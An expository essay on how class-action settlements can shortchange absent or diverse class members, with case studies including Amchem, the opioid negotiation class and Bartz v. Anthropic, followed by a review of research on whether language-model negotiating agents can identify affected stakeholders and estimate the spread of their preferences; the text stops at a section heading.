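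Even minor settlement terms can cost class members their money. Erichson and Leib describe a suit over unpaid overtime on cruise ships in which several hundred workers' claims arrived after the deadline, though many were postmarked before it. Class counsel wanted the company to pay the late claims, but the company objected, and the judge rejected them because the agreement set the deadline.

### People who are ill and people who may fall ill

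Asbestos can cause cancer decades after someone breathes it in. On a single day in January 1993, lawyers filed a class action against twenty former asbestos manufacturers and a settlement of it. The class was made up of people who had been exposed to the companies' asbestos at work or through a family member and had not yet sued. There may have been millions of them. Some already had cancer, while others felt well and might never fall ill.

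The settlement set ranges of payments for particular diseases, with no adjustment for inflation. Only a few claimants each year could refuse the payment and go to court. Members who were already ill wanted generous payments immediately, while those who were still healthy needed a fund that would last for decades and keep pace with prices. At 3 percent inflation, a fixed payment of $50,000 to someone who fell ill 25 years after the settlement would be worth about $24,000 in settlement-year dollars (50,000/1.03²⁵). A negotiator who gave up inflation protection for higher payments now would move money from the healthy members to those already ill.

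The Supreme Court rejected the class in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that members had been exposed to different products for different lengths of time, and had different illnesses or none. Their shared exposure and interest in a fair settlement did not outweigh these differences. The named plaintiffs included both ill and healthy people, but each represented the whole class, so nobody had the job of bargaining for the healthy members alone. Ginsburg concluded that the deal had "no structural assurance of fair and adequate representation" for the different groups.

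The Court also doubted that notice could protect people who didn't know they had been near asbestos, or who couldn't foresee what it might do to them. A judge can still certify a class formed only to settle without asking whether a trial would be manageable, but must examine the other requirements at least as closely as usual. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, gave more weight to the need for a settlement because asbestos victims often waited years for courts to hear their cases.

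An agent that mistakenly merged the claimants into one party wanting the largest possible payment could get the total right and still miss the conflict among them that decided the case.

### A $100 million settlement that costs $30 million

Suppose a company agrees to a $100 million fund for ten million customers. Each can claim $10, and the company keeps whatever nobody claims. Class counsel receive $25 million. If 5 percent of the customers claim, 500,000 people share $5 million, and $70 million goes back to the company. The result would be very different if the claimants divided everything left after fees:

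| | Unclaimed money returns to the company | Claimants share all the money left after fees |
|---|---|---|
| Members who claim | $5 million ($10 each) | $75 million ($150 each) |
| Members who don't claim | $0 | $0 |
| Class counsel | $25 million | $25 million |
| Cost to the company | $30 million | $100 million |

In both versions, 9.5 million people receive nothing and lose the right to sue. If the company had overcharged every customer by $10, the class would have lost $100 million. Under the deal in the first column, its members recover $5 million and bear the other $95 million. An agent that relied on the headline figure would overstate the company's loss by $70 million and treat the customers as fully compensated.

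Class counsel and the defendant can both gain from such a deal. Courts often set fees as a percentage of the settlement, so a higher stated value can increase counsel's fee, while a burdensome claim form reduces what the company pays. Erichson and Leib describe other ways to inflate the apparent value, such as coupons that few people will use and promises to do things the company has already done. A judge can weaken counsel's incentive to inflate the value by basing the fee on what class members actually receive. In the example, counsel would then get 25 percent of $5 million, or $1.25 million, and each additional claim would increase their fee.

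A food-label case came close to the example. Erichson and Leib quote the federal appeals court for the western states, which overturned a settlement with the food company ConAgra in *Briseño v. Henderson* (2021). The parties had said the deal could be worth more than $100 million, but ConAgra paid less than $8 million, of which about $1 million went to the class and $5.85 million to the class's lawyers. Just over 0.5 percent of the 15 million class members had filed claims.

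That rate was low even for a consumer case. For *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), the US Federal Trade Commission collected data from the firms that administer settlements. The median claims rate was 9 percent in cases where members had to file a claim. The average weighted by the number of people notified was 4 percent, so rates tended to be lower in larger cases. The 5 percent in the example is therefore realistic for a large consumer settlement.

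The company's insurer may pay some of the $30 million, and its shareholders or customers may bear the rest. When shareholders sue a company over a fall in its share price, current shareholders largely fund the payments to people who bought at the inflated price. A pension fund that belongs to both groups partly funds its own payment, and lawyers' fees reduce what it gets back.

### A class that would have voted

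Thousands of American cities and counties sought money from opioid manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies for the cost of responding to addiction and overdoses. The federal courts sent the cases to Judge Dan Polster in Ohio, who wanted a quick settlement. The companies wanted one that would end all the claims. But the places with the largest claims could afford to sue alone, and if they opted out, the companies would still face their most dangerous opponents after settling with everyone else.

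McGovern and Rubenstein (2020), in *The Negotiation Class*, proposed a way to keep large and small claimants together. Both law professors were also advising Polster on the litigation. Their plan had five steps:

1. Active members agree on a formula for dividing any future settlement and on rules for voting on it.
2. Their lawyers ask the judge to certify a class only for negotiation.
3. Members receive notice of the formula and the voting rules, and have one chance to opt out.
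4. The lawyers negotiate a total sum with the defendants.
5. Members vote on it. If a large enough majority accepts, the deal binds everyone in the class, subject to the judge's approval.

In September 2019, Polster certified such a class for every city and county in the country. It included Los Angeles County, with about 10 million people, and Kalawao County in Hawaii, with 86. The formula for dividing the money among counties gave equal weight to the quantity of opioids, overdose deaths and cases of opioid use disorder. A deal needed 75 percent support by number of members, by population and by share of the money. Places that had already sued and those that had not were counted separately, so there were six counts, and a deal had to pass all of them. Small places could have blocked a deal by their number, whereas bondholders' votes depend only on how much they hold.

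Only 556 of 34,458 cities and counties opted out of the class, according to the Sixth Circuit's *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2020). That is weak evidence that the other 98 percent approved, because they had to decide before anyone knew the settlement amount. Ohio's attorney general compared the choice to buying "a pig in a poke". Attorneys general from 37 states opposed the class, arguing that it interfered with the states' authority over their own local governments. Six Ohio cities appealed. The formula for dividing a settlement stopped at the county level, so a city that stayed in would have to bargain with its county for a share.

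*The Short Unhappy Life of the Negotiation Class* (Mullenix, 2023) argues that the promise of democracy was "illusory" because lawyers dominated the process. Mullenix had advised Texas public bodies that opted out, but McGovern and Rubenstein had themselves conceded that lawyers would probably do most of the bargaining over the formula. Mullenix also reports complaints that the notice explained too little about the money and the voting. The vote never took place, so nobody knows whether it would have given small places real influence.

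The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed the certification by two votes to one. The majority held that Rule 23 provides for classes that litigate or settle, but not for classes that only negotiate, and that a judge cannot invent a new kind. It did not decide whether the class treated its members fairly. Judge Karen Nelson Moore dissented, noting that judges had used settlement classes for decades before the rule included them, and that Polster could still have offered members a second chance to leave the class. Mullenix found that no other federal court had since certified a negotiation class.

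The cities and counties also represented their residents. A county's vote would have counted for all of them, including people with an addiction and the families of people who had died, and some might have disagreed with their officials about what the money was for. An agent that consulted all 34,458 members would still not have heard from those residents.

### Authors, publishers and Anthropic

Absent class members did much better in *Bartz v. Anthropic* than in the food-label case. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. According to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), a judge found that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was lawful, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

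Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the deal in July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the number of works at 482,460 and the payment at about $3,000 per work before costs. Lawyers' fees, expenses and an administration reserve take about $122 million of the fund, leaving roughly $2,855 per listed work, not counting interest. None of the money goes back to Anthropic. Members who claimed will normally share any money left after the first payments.

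By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works, leaving about 42,000 unclaimed. This is a share of works rather than owners, and a work can have several owners. People have far more reason to fill in a form for $3,000 than for $10. The administrator also collected addresses from more than 170 publishers, several writers' organisations and commercial databases, and successfully sent notices to people linked to 99.5 percent of the works. Owners who neither filed a claim nor opted out gave up their legal claims against Anthropic without payment.

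Authors and publishers were on the same side against Anthropic but had opposing interests in dividing the payment. Owners of a non-educational book could choose a default split, while owners of an educational book had to follow their publishing contracts. At $2,855 per work, the author would get about $1,430 from an even split and about $710 under a contract that left the author a quarter. If the owners cannot agree, a special master (a neutral lawyer appointed by the court) decides, and nobody can appeal. Two objectors complained about this process, partly because they thought the special master would favour publishers. The judge, who had reviewed the special master's record and his certification that he had no conflicts, overruled them.

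Disagreement over the split also delays payment. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website announced that first payments should go out by November 15, 2026, but only for works whose owners had agreed on shares and provided payment details. The administrator holds back the money for the rest. An author who needs cash quickly may therefore accept a smaller share than the contract allows, while a large publisher has less reason to do so. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported several appeals against the approval. The settlement website later stated that the parties considered the deal in effect, provided no late appeal goes forward.

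Many other writers fell outside the class. A book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a US copyright registration made within five years of publication. The registration also had to predate Anthropic's download or come within three months of publication. A book that met these conditions was still excluded if it was not on the agreed list of works. Federal employees, several Italian publishers and writers with unregistered books asked the judge to widen the class. She held that non-members had no standing to object and that their claims survived the settlement.

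Those claims may be worth little. An owner who registered in time can seek statutory damages, which are set by law and don't require proof of financial loss. An author who registered too late would generally have to prove the actual loss or the infringer's profits, perhaps for a single book. But the settlement leaves these authors with the same fallback as before, so their exclusion isn't harmful in the sense used here. An agent that listed everyone whose books Anthropic took would have to distinguish these authors from class members who lost their claims by missing the deadline.

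### When both sides want the judge to approve

Before a settlement, each side's lawyers look for weaknesses in the other side's case, and the judge learns from the argument. After they sign, both sides want the judge to approve the deal. *Notes from the Cave* (1995), by Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, and Karin Schwartz, describes the resulting problem. The judge has to protect absent class members but depends on these lawyers for information, and nobody in the courtroom has the job of arguing that the deal pays members too little. Weinstein raised this problem even though he was a leading supporter of handling mass claims together.

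Class members who object can supply some of the missing argument against a settlement. But they have little reason to do so when they stand to gain $10, and even a well-founded objection takes time and usually a lawyer. Some objectors have threatened to delay a settlement unless someone paid them to withdraw. Since 2018, Rule 23 has required a judge's approval for such payments.

In *Bartz*, the court received 54 objections or comments and overruled every objection. Many objectors thought $3,000 was too low. The notice had told members that statutory damages could range from $200 to $150,000 per work, which comes to between $96 million and $72 billion for the whole list. The judge answered that members could also have lost at trial and received nothing, or waited years for appeals. Class counsel first asked for $300 million in fees, then for $187.5 million, and she awarded $101.6 million.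 Her cut from the second request left about $178 more for each listed work. Several people had objected to the fees, but she explained the award mainly by the hours the lawyers had worked, so it is hard to say how much the objections mattered.

Opting out works best for people with large claims. McGovern and Rubenstein note that someone with a small claim gains nothing by leaving, and that a defendant hardly cares if they do. Members also need to receive and understand the notice. In *Bartz*, co-authors Esquivel and Castells learned of the settlement just after the deadline. Esquivel, who lives in Mexico, could not understand the notice and stated that there was no Spanish translation. She then had a stroke, and sent her opt-out request seven weeks late. The judge accepted both co-authors' requests but refused one from a Beverly Hills entertainment lawyer to whom the administrator had mailed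 three notices.

Subclasses address the conflict in *Amchem* most directly. Each group gets its own named plaintiffs and, if necessary, its own lawyers. The NFL head-injury settlement separated retired players with a diagnosis from those without one, and its payments rise with inflation. Mullenix reports that the law professor Alan Morrison still considered the division of the money arbitrary, because a small group of lawyers had decided it. Each additional subclass also makes a deal slower and more expensive. Someone must notice that two groups have different interests before the judge can separate them, so a negotiator who treats them as one group will not propose a subclass.

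### What small claims are worth without a class action

Most absent class members could not realistically bring a better lawsuit of their own. The Sixth Circuit cites a 1974 Supreme Court case in which the plaintiff's own stake was $70, too little for any competent lawyer to take on a complex antitrust case. McGovern and Rubenstein give the example of 50,000 drivers who each have a $1,000 problem with their windscreen wipers. Together they have lost $50 million, but none of them can afford to sue alone. A government agency could penalise the manufacturer but usually would not distribute the money to the drivers.

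Without a class action, the 500,000 claimants in the $100 million example would probably have received nothing, and the company would have kept the entire overcharge. A settlement that pays the lawyers five times as much as the members still costs the company $30 million, and the prospect of such costs may deter other companies from overcharging.

This is a good reason to allow class actions, but a weaker reason to approve a particular settlement. Once a class exists, its alternative to settling is to continue the case. Suppose it had a 40 percent chance of winning $100 million at trial, with a quarter going to the lawyers and the rest to members who claim. The expected payment to members would be 0.4 × $75 million, or $30 million, six times what they got from the settlement. An agent that compared the deal only with what one customer could win alone would approve almost any settlement.

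## Can language models tell who is affected and what they want?

A negotiating agent would have to do more than work out what the negotiating parties want to keep absent people in its stakeholder model. It would also have to list who a deal affects and estimate how wishes differ within a group that one party represents. Researchers have tested these abilities separately and mostly outside negotiation. Language models seem better at working out what a single counterparty wants than at estimating the range of wishes within a group.

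### Listing who is affected

*An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks* (Ofsa and Topcu, 2025) is a small, direct test of how well an old model, ChatGPT-3.5, lists stakeholders. The task, taken from a NASA design competition, was to plan a mission that sends four astronauts to the dwarf planet Ceres and costs no more than $3 billion a year. Ofsa and Topcu wrote a reference list of 12 stakeholders, gave the model the problem in 25 separate conversations, and compared each answer with their list.

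On average, ChatGPT named 6.76 of the 12 stakeholders. It also named about five that the researchers considered too specific for early planning, such as a particular NASA laboratory, and almost none that were plainly wrong. Every answer included NASA's administration and its mission operations. The model generally did well with people and organisations that could be "spoken to" during planning. It never listed the environment the crew would have to survive, although the prompt said a stakeholder could be an environmental factor. It also consistently missed the US government, which pays for NASA.

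NASA acts for the government, much as a pension fund acts for pensioners. The comparison is loose, because a government is neither diffuse nor weak, and a reader might think that "NASA" already covers it. The answers about the crew are closer to the problem in a debt negotiation. About half of them left out the astronauts, often naming the committee that selects astronauts instead. An agent makes the same mistake if it lists a pension fund's trustees but not its pensioners.

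Asking the model several times fills some of these gaps. If each answer has a 50 percent chance of including the crew, five independent answers will all omit the crew only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). But if the model misses the government every time, asking again won't help find it.

ChatGPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and later work suggests that models readily name stakeholders when asked. *ECHO* (2025) describes a method for anticipating harms from AI systems, which uses GPT-4 to list the stakeholders in medical diagnosis and in hiring. The model proposed so many roles that the researchers kept only four for each. For diagnosis, they chose patients, marginalised patient groups, the developer and the healthcare institution.

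Instructions can also set how many parties a model lists. The prompt in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tells a model to begin with the people who carry out or directly experience a decision, to work outward to those one or two steps removed, and to name at least six parties. In a check that repeated one scenario, the model named five or six each time. But a model can meet the quota and still miss the right people. An agent asked for six parties to Ethiopia's bond exchange could name the finance ministry, the bondholder committee, the committee's lawyers, the IMF, the official creditors and the clearing system, and leave out a retired bondholder.

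An agent that produces a long list of affected groups also has to choose among them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that helps doctors take notes, which affects patients, families, insurers and hospital administrators. Listing everyone can seem intractable, so the paper advises designers to identify the most consequential groups early. In a restructuring, identifying those groups depends on knowing who bears the losses, which an agent can't work out without details such as whether an employer has to cover a pension fund's losses.

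*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is a larger test of omissions, with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write criteria for analysing 100 moral dilemmas, and another model checks whether each point in a human expert's criteria appears among them. The study examines whether existing tests are sensitive enough to detect the moral reasoning that models already display. Even a perfect score would not show that a model notices affected people without a cue, because a moral dilemma makes clear that someone's interests are at stake, while an offer sheet with a column for "the Fund" does not. A November survey, *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), still lists stakeholder identification among the topics that need more research.

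### Reading one counterparty

An agent gets far more information about the party it is talking to. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents use this information. Two agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. In each trial, the researchers randomly drew the weight each side gave to each term. A side's score was the weighted sum of what it got, rescaled so that 0 was its walk-away point and 1 was its ideal contract.

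The experiment had four conditions with 100 trials each: neither agent, only the buyer, only the seller, or both received a list of the other side's priorities, sorted into "critical", "important" and "flexible". The agents ran on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before each message. The researchers used a language model to extract beliefs from this reasoning, such as "the seller wants a higher price". A belief counted as correct if it named one of the five terms that mattered most to the other side and got the direction of that side's preference right.

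Informed buyers were more than 70 percent accurate by the middle of the talks. Informed sellers improved more slowly. Agents without the list of the other side's priorities did worse than informed ones but better than chance, so they had learned something from the conversation. Their results are the better guide to real negotiations, where nobody gets such a list. The informed agents' accuracy partly measures whether they repeated what the prompt had told them.

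The information did little for the agents that had it:

| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller was informed, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The turn-by-turn record suggests this happened because sellers tended to move their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted, and gained little or nothing on their own priorities when they did. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer won in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. The final price depended much more on the first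 price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down, before each offer, what they would concede and what they would demand in return. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed talks from 13 to 20 percent without making the deals more efficient. The experiments gave broadly similar results with another model, DeepSeek-R1. The informed seller again helped the buyer (+0.070) and lost slightly (−0.016), although this time buyers were accommodating too.

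The instructions may explain some of the sellers' generosity. Both agents were told that "Making a deal is important!" and their walk-away point was the worst contract the rules allowed, so almost any deal was better than none. But informed agents were also told to use the other side's priorities as leverage, and the sellers mostly failed to do so.

Facts about the buyer changed the seller's offers in the buyer's favour, so the buyer was part of the seller's stakeholder model in the sense used here. A description of the pensioners behind a fund might soften an agent's demands in the same way. But the buyer was also in the conversation, rejecting offers and asking for better ones, so the experiment can't show whether the sellers would have been as generous to an absent stakeholder they had only read about.

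### Updating beliefs when six parties talk

With more parties, an agent has more wishes to keep track of. Bayesian opponent modelling is a systematic way to do this. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about what a party wants and shifts probability towards those that fit what the party does. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, apply the method to both offers and messages:

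P(*h* | *d*, *z*) ∝ P(*d* | *h*) × P(*z* | *h*) × P(*h*)

Here *h* is a hypothesis about how much the party cares about each issue, *d* is its latest offer, and *z* is the preference a language model extracts from its message. P(*h*) is the probability of the hypothesis before this turn. The agent multiplies it by how likely the offer and the message would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

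Suppose an agent thinks a union is equally likely to put 50 percent or 20 percent of its weight on local jobs. The union makes an offer that has a likelihood of 0.6 under the first hypothesis and 0.3 under the second, and says that jobs matter to it. The method sets the likelihood of that statement equal to the weight on jobs, which is 0.5 or 0.2. Multiplying the two likelihoods by the prior probability of 0.5 gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the first hypothesis and 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03 for the second. After rescaling these values to sum to 1, the agent is 83 percent confident that the union puts half its weight on jobs.

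Konishi and colleagues tested the method in simulated talks about building a sports facility, with a union, a mayor and an environmental group among the six parties. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals satisfied all six. Agents running on GPT-4.1 reached such a deal in 37 percent of 500 negotiations without the method and in 62 percent when all of them used it. With a version of the method that learned only from offers, the rate was 56 percent. When the agents asked the language model to estimate the others' scores directly, the rate fell to 32 percent, although one agent's estimates were on average almost as accurate as the Bayesian ones. As in the car negotiation, understanding the other side fairly well did not guarantee a better result.

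The formula also shows why this method would struggle with absent people. A party that makes no offers and sends no messages supplies neither *d* nor *z*, so the agent's belief about that party stays at the initial assumption, P(*h*), however long the talks last.

The representative's messages are a poor substitute. The method gives each party a single set of preferences, so none of its hypotheses covers a fund that represents both retirees who need cash and younger members who would rather wait. More evidence would just make the agent more confident in whichever single profile fits best. The method also assumes that parties tell the truth about what they want. If class counsel stressed speed because a quick deal would bring their fee sooner, the agent would attribute the impatience to the class. A designer could add hypotheses about subgroups, but would first have to suspect that those subgroups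 exist.

### Right on average, wrong about the group

An agent can estimate a group's average wishes correctly and still misjudge a deal. Suppose a factory has exposed 1,000 people to a toxic chemical. Half of them want cash and half want medical monitoring, which means regular tests to catch illness early. Each person rates a deal at 10 if they get only what they prefer, 2 if they get only the other, and 6 if they get half of each. Every option costs the defendant the same.

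| Terms | Rating by an imagined average member | Members who want cash | Members who want monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for everyone | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Half cash, half monitoring | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Each member chooses | 6 | 10 | 10 |

An agent that treated the class as one average member would rate the three deals equally. It would correctly give cash for everyone an average rating of 6, but it would miss the 500 people who rate that deal at 2. It would also have no reason to propose letting each member choose, which costs nothing extra and which everyone would rate at 10.

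Language models are prone to a form of this error called under-dispersion, in which the answers they give when simulating many people vary less than real people's answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The model then acted as that person's "digital twin" in 19 new studies that the person also took. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 measures, and the difference was statistically significant for 140 of them.

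The personal detail improved accuracy surprisingly little. On a scale where 1 means that every twin's answer matched its human's, twins with full profiles scored 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, twins given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Full profiles did help in ranking people against one another, but the average correlation was still only about 0.20. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall.

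Two other biases would matter in a settlement or a restructuring. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education, so an agent might misjudge poorer claimants most. The twins also tended to answer perfectly on questions with objectively correct answers, when people did not. An agent with this bias might assume that a small holder of Ethiopia's bond can work out what a warrant is worth.

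Language models can match people's average response realistically without predicting how individuals differ. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) examines twins built from the data of the same people they are compared with. In one experiment, changing the wording of a choice shifted human answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94. But the twins' answers barely predicted which individuals would answer differently from the rest (correlation 0.003). The averages were not reliable either. In another experiment, people's answers shifted by 0.74 in one direction and the twins' by 0.24 in the other.

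### A housing project near home

A study of local opposition to affordable housing shows how errors about subgroups can cancel out. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open-weight models with 843 Americans who rated a proposed project, on a scale of 1 to 4, if it stood two miles from their home and if it stood an eighth of a mile away. People supported the nearby project less, and the drop was larger among homeowners than among renters. The researchers gave the models a political party and a housing status to represent, and measured whether they reproduced that difference.

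Qwen 2.5 14B came closest, and was the only one of the eight to fall within the margin that the researchers had set in advance. Its results by party look much worse:

| Extra drop in support among owners | Real people | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.194 | −0.181 |
| Republicans | −0.335 | −0.044 |
| Independents | −0.326 | −0.500 |
| Average of the three | −0.285 | −0.242 |

The model understated the gap among Republicans, predicting almost none, and overstated it among independents. A planner who saw only the bottom row would trust the model and misjudge which homeowners would object.

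Qwen's answers also varied too little within each group, with about a tenth of the human variance in the typical combination of party, housing status and question. Two other models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, gave the same answer every time in at least half of the combinations. Asking for a reason before the answer, instead of only an answer, changed 21 to 35 percent of the answers in the three models the researchers tested this way. These were small models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

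### Do more people or more details help?

Simulating a larger crowd may not help much. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and had them answer a personality questionnaire. They measured "coverage", roughly the share of real people who had at least one simulated person with similar answers. Coverage ranged from 6 to 80 percent depending on the model, and increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely improved it.

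The researchers call this persona collapse, meaning that different persona descriptions produce similar behaviour. Its severity depended on the task. One model chose the neutral answer 84 percent of the time on the personality questionnaire, but gave the widest range of answers of the eight models on moral questions. An agent that describes varied opinions on one subject may therefore still fail to distinguish between people on another.

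The models' in-character introductions included gender 89 percent of the time and country 86 percent, but age only 30 percent and social class 23 percent. Age and wealth largely determine whether a pensioner can wait for a bond to mature. An agent with the same tendency could describe a fund's members as diverse but omit the differences that matter most to the deal.

These results are limited because most of the models were small and open-weight, and none was a leading commercial model. The human comparison group was also American, while the invented personas came from many countries, so the two groups wouldn't match perfectly even if the simulation were flawless.

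Describing people in more detail can make a model's predictions about them less accurate. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision-making style and background. In one large model, the average distance between the personas' internal representations fell by nearly 60 percent. Distances inside a model don't necessarily translate into behaviour, but detailed customer profiles also predicted responses in marketing tests less accurately (51 to 53 percent) than personas with only an age and a gender (62 percent). The models also failed to preserve disagreements between real demographic groups.

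A model can also exaggerate the differences between groups while shrinking those within them. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, the models that followed their personas most faithfully put people with "high" and "low" levels of a trait more than six standard deviations apart. Psychologists consider a difference of two standard deviations huge. Such an agent would treat every retiree in a fund as desperate for cash and every young member as happy to wait.

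### Why a good guesser makes everyone alike

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, offer a simple explanation. Suppose 60 percent of a group hold opinion A and 40 percent hold B, and a model has to guess the opinion of one member at a time. If it answers A with probability *q*, its chance of being right is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

The model's accuracy is highest when *q* = 1, meaning it always answers A and is right 60 percent of the time. If it answered A for 60 percent of members, to match the actual split in the group, it would be right only 52 percent of the time. Training that rewards correct guesses about individuals therefore teaches a model to predict the majority's answer for everyone, leaving out the minority.

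The proof is correct, but it doesn't fit every stage of training. In the first stage, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next word, and it scores best when those probabilities match the true proportions, here 60 and 40 percent. The explanation fits later stages better, because they reward a single good answer. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It compared models before and after the later training, which cut the variance of their estimates by about a factor of ten and generally increased their bias.

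### When a model's estimate beats a person's

Amin and colleagues' main result is more favourable to language models. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the judgments of at least 50 members of the group. The models were more accurate than individual people making the same estimate, even people who belonged to the group. For women, one estimate from a good model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own judgments.

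This is possible because one person's opinion is weak evidence of what a group thinks. If half of the group would call a comment toxic, an estimate based on one member's answer will be either 0 or 100 percent, which is off by 50 points. The typical error from *n* answers is 50/√*n* points, or about 29 points with three people and 22 with five. A model can match samples this small with a fairly rough estimate, but it would need to be much better to replace a survey of 100 members, which would have a typical error of 5 points. Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison for digital twins and found that the twins' average answer was about as informative as asking ten people.

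The advantage also shrinks where an agent would need it most. In a second dataset, on the safety of chatbot conversations, errors grew as groups became more specific and were generally larger for racial minorities. Humans were better than most models at recognising which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Letting a model reason at length often made its estimates worse, apparently because it began to apply its own definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say. Amin and colleagues warn against assuming, without further tests, that the results apply to political or moral questions.

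They also estimated only averages, so this doesn't contradict the findings on under-dispersion. For a yes-or-no question, though, the average shows how the class divides. If an agent correctly estimates that 50 percent would choose cash, it knows that the other 50 percent would not. Asking a model for the share is therefore safer than asking it to play a typical member. The answer is less informative when a deal has several terms, because knowing what share of the class wants cash and what share wants a quick payment doesn't show how many people want both.

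*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) compared two ways of simulating a population, using data on 2,414 respondents to a Turkish survey. When a model acted as 40 of these people one at a time, the most popular option got an average of 69 percent of the answers. When it estimated the whole distribution in one step, the most popular option got 36 percent. Estimating the distribution directly also brought the answers closer to real survey results in three families of models. But it overcorrected, raising the spread of answers from about half the human level to between 26 and 37 percent above it.

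In a test on a past Turkish election, a model acting as individual voters gave the largest party 88 percent of the vote instead of its actual 42.6 percent. When the model estimated the vote shares directly, it was off by only about 5 percent of the vote in total. However, the result was public before the model's training ended, so Özkan attributes this accuracy to memory. Memory wouldn't help a model estimate how the members of a particular pension fund would divide over a new offer.

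### From surveys to offers

Almost all of the evidence on varied groups comes from surveys and ratings, in which a researcher asks the model about a group or tells it to play one of its members. In a negotiation, the agent may get no such prompt. If it could estimate how pensioners would divide over a deal but didn't do so unprompted, it would bargain worse than its survey results suggest. It could also do better than in the surveys if it had the pension fund's annual report and used the members' ages and loss-sharing rules in it.

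Özkan moved from opinions to actions by having a model play Turkish survey respondents who had to book a flight from Istanbul to Berlin. Across 60 trials, the model chose the cheapest option 80 percent of the time. High-income characters chose comfort in 32 percent of trials and middle-income ones in 7 percent, but income rarely outweighed the preference for a low price. A negotiating agent might likewise be told that retirees can't wait for their money and still choose the terms with the highest total payout.

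That would be an inference from one model and one simple task. The car negotiation gives it some support, because accurate beliefs there did not reliably lead to good trades. But each agent in that experiment represented only itself, and each party in the six-way talks had a single set of preferences. Neither experiment had a counterparty represent a varied group and measured whether the offers changed when the group changed.

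## Do language models give unnamed losers their due weight?

An agent that knows about the pensioners and can estimate what they want may still give their losses too little weight. One simple standard is that two people who lose the same amount and can bear it equally well should count the same, whether or not the agent knows their names. People often depart from this standard when they give to charity, and some language models depart from it further.

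### One child and several million

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that a six-year-old girl who needs an operation will attract many donations, while few people care if lower taxes cause a slight rise in hospital deaths. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to a specific person than to an anonymous group in the same need. In the classic experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), some participants read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and saw her photograph, while others read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people. The first group gave substantially more. People who were taught about the effect gave less to Rokia but no more to the millions.

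In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) tested four possible causes of the effect: vivid details, the certainty of the harm, its timing, and the share of the people at risk whom a donor can save. They found the most support for the last one. A girl trapped in a well is a group of one, so rescuing her saves everyone at risk. But the size of the group often depends on how it is described. If a deal wipes out the savings of 1,000 retirees in a fund with 50,000 members, the same loss can be described as ruining all of those retirees or 2 percent of the fund's members.

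Researchers often measure the effect with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual answers (the pooled standard deviation):

*d* = (average gift to the named victim − average gift to the unnamed victims) / standard deviation

A meta-analysis of 41 results, which Raiyan (2026) uses as a benchmark in *Narrative over Numbers*, found an average effect of about *d* = 0.10 for a single named person and close to zero for named groups. If gifts have a standard deviation of $1.20, a *d* of 0.10 means a difference of 12 cents. Even this small effect is disputed. Raiyan cites a large replication of the Rokia experiment that found no effect on hypothetical donations, and *The elusive power of the individual victim* found that appeals about one victim worked no better than appeals about many.

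### Sixteen models with five dollars each

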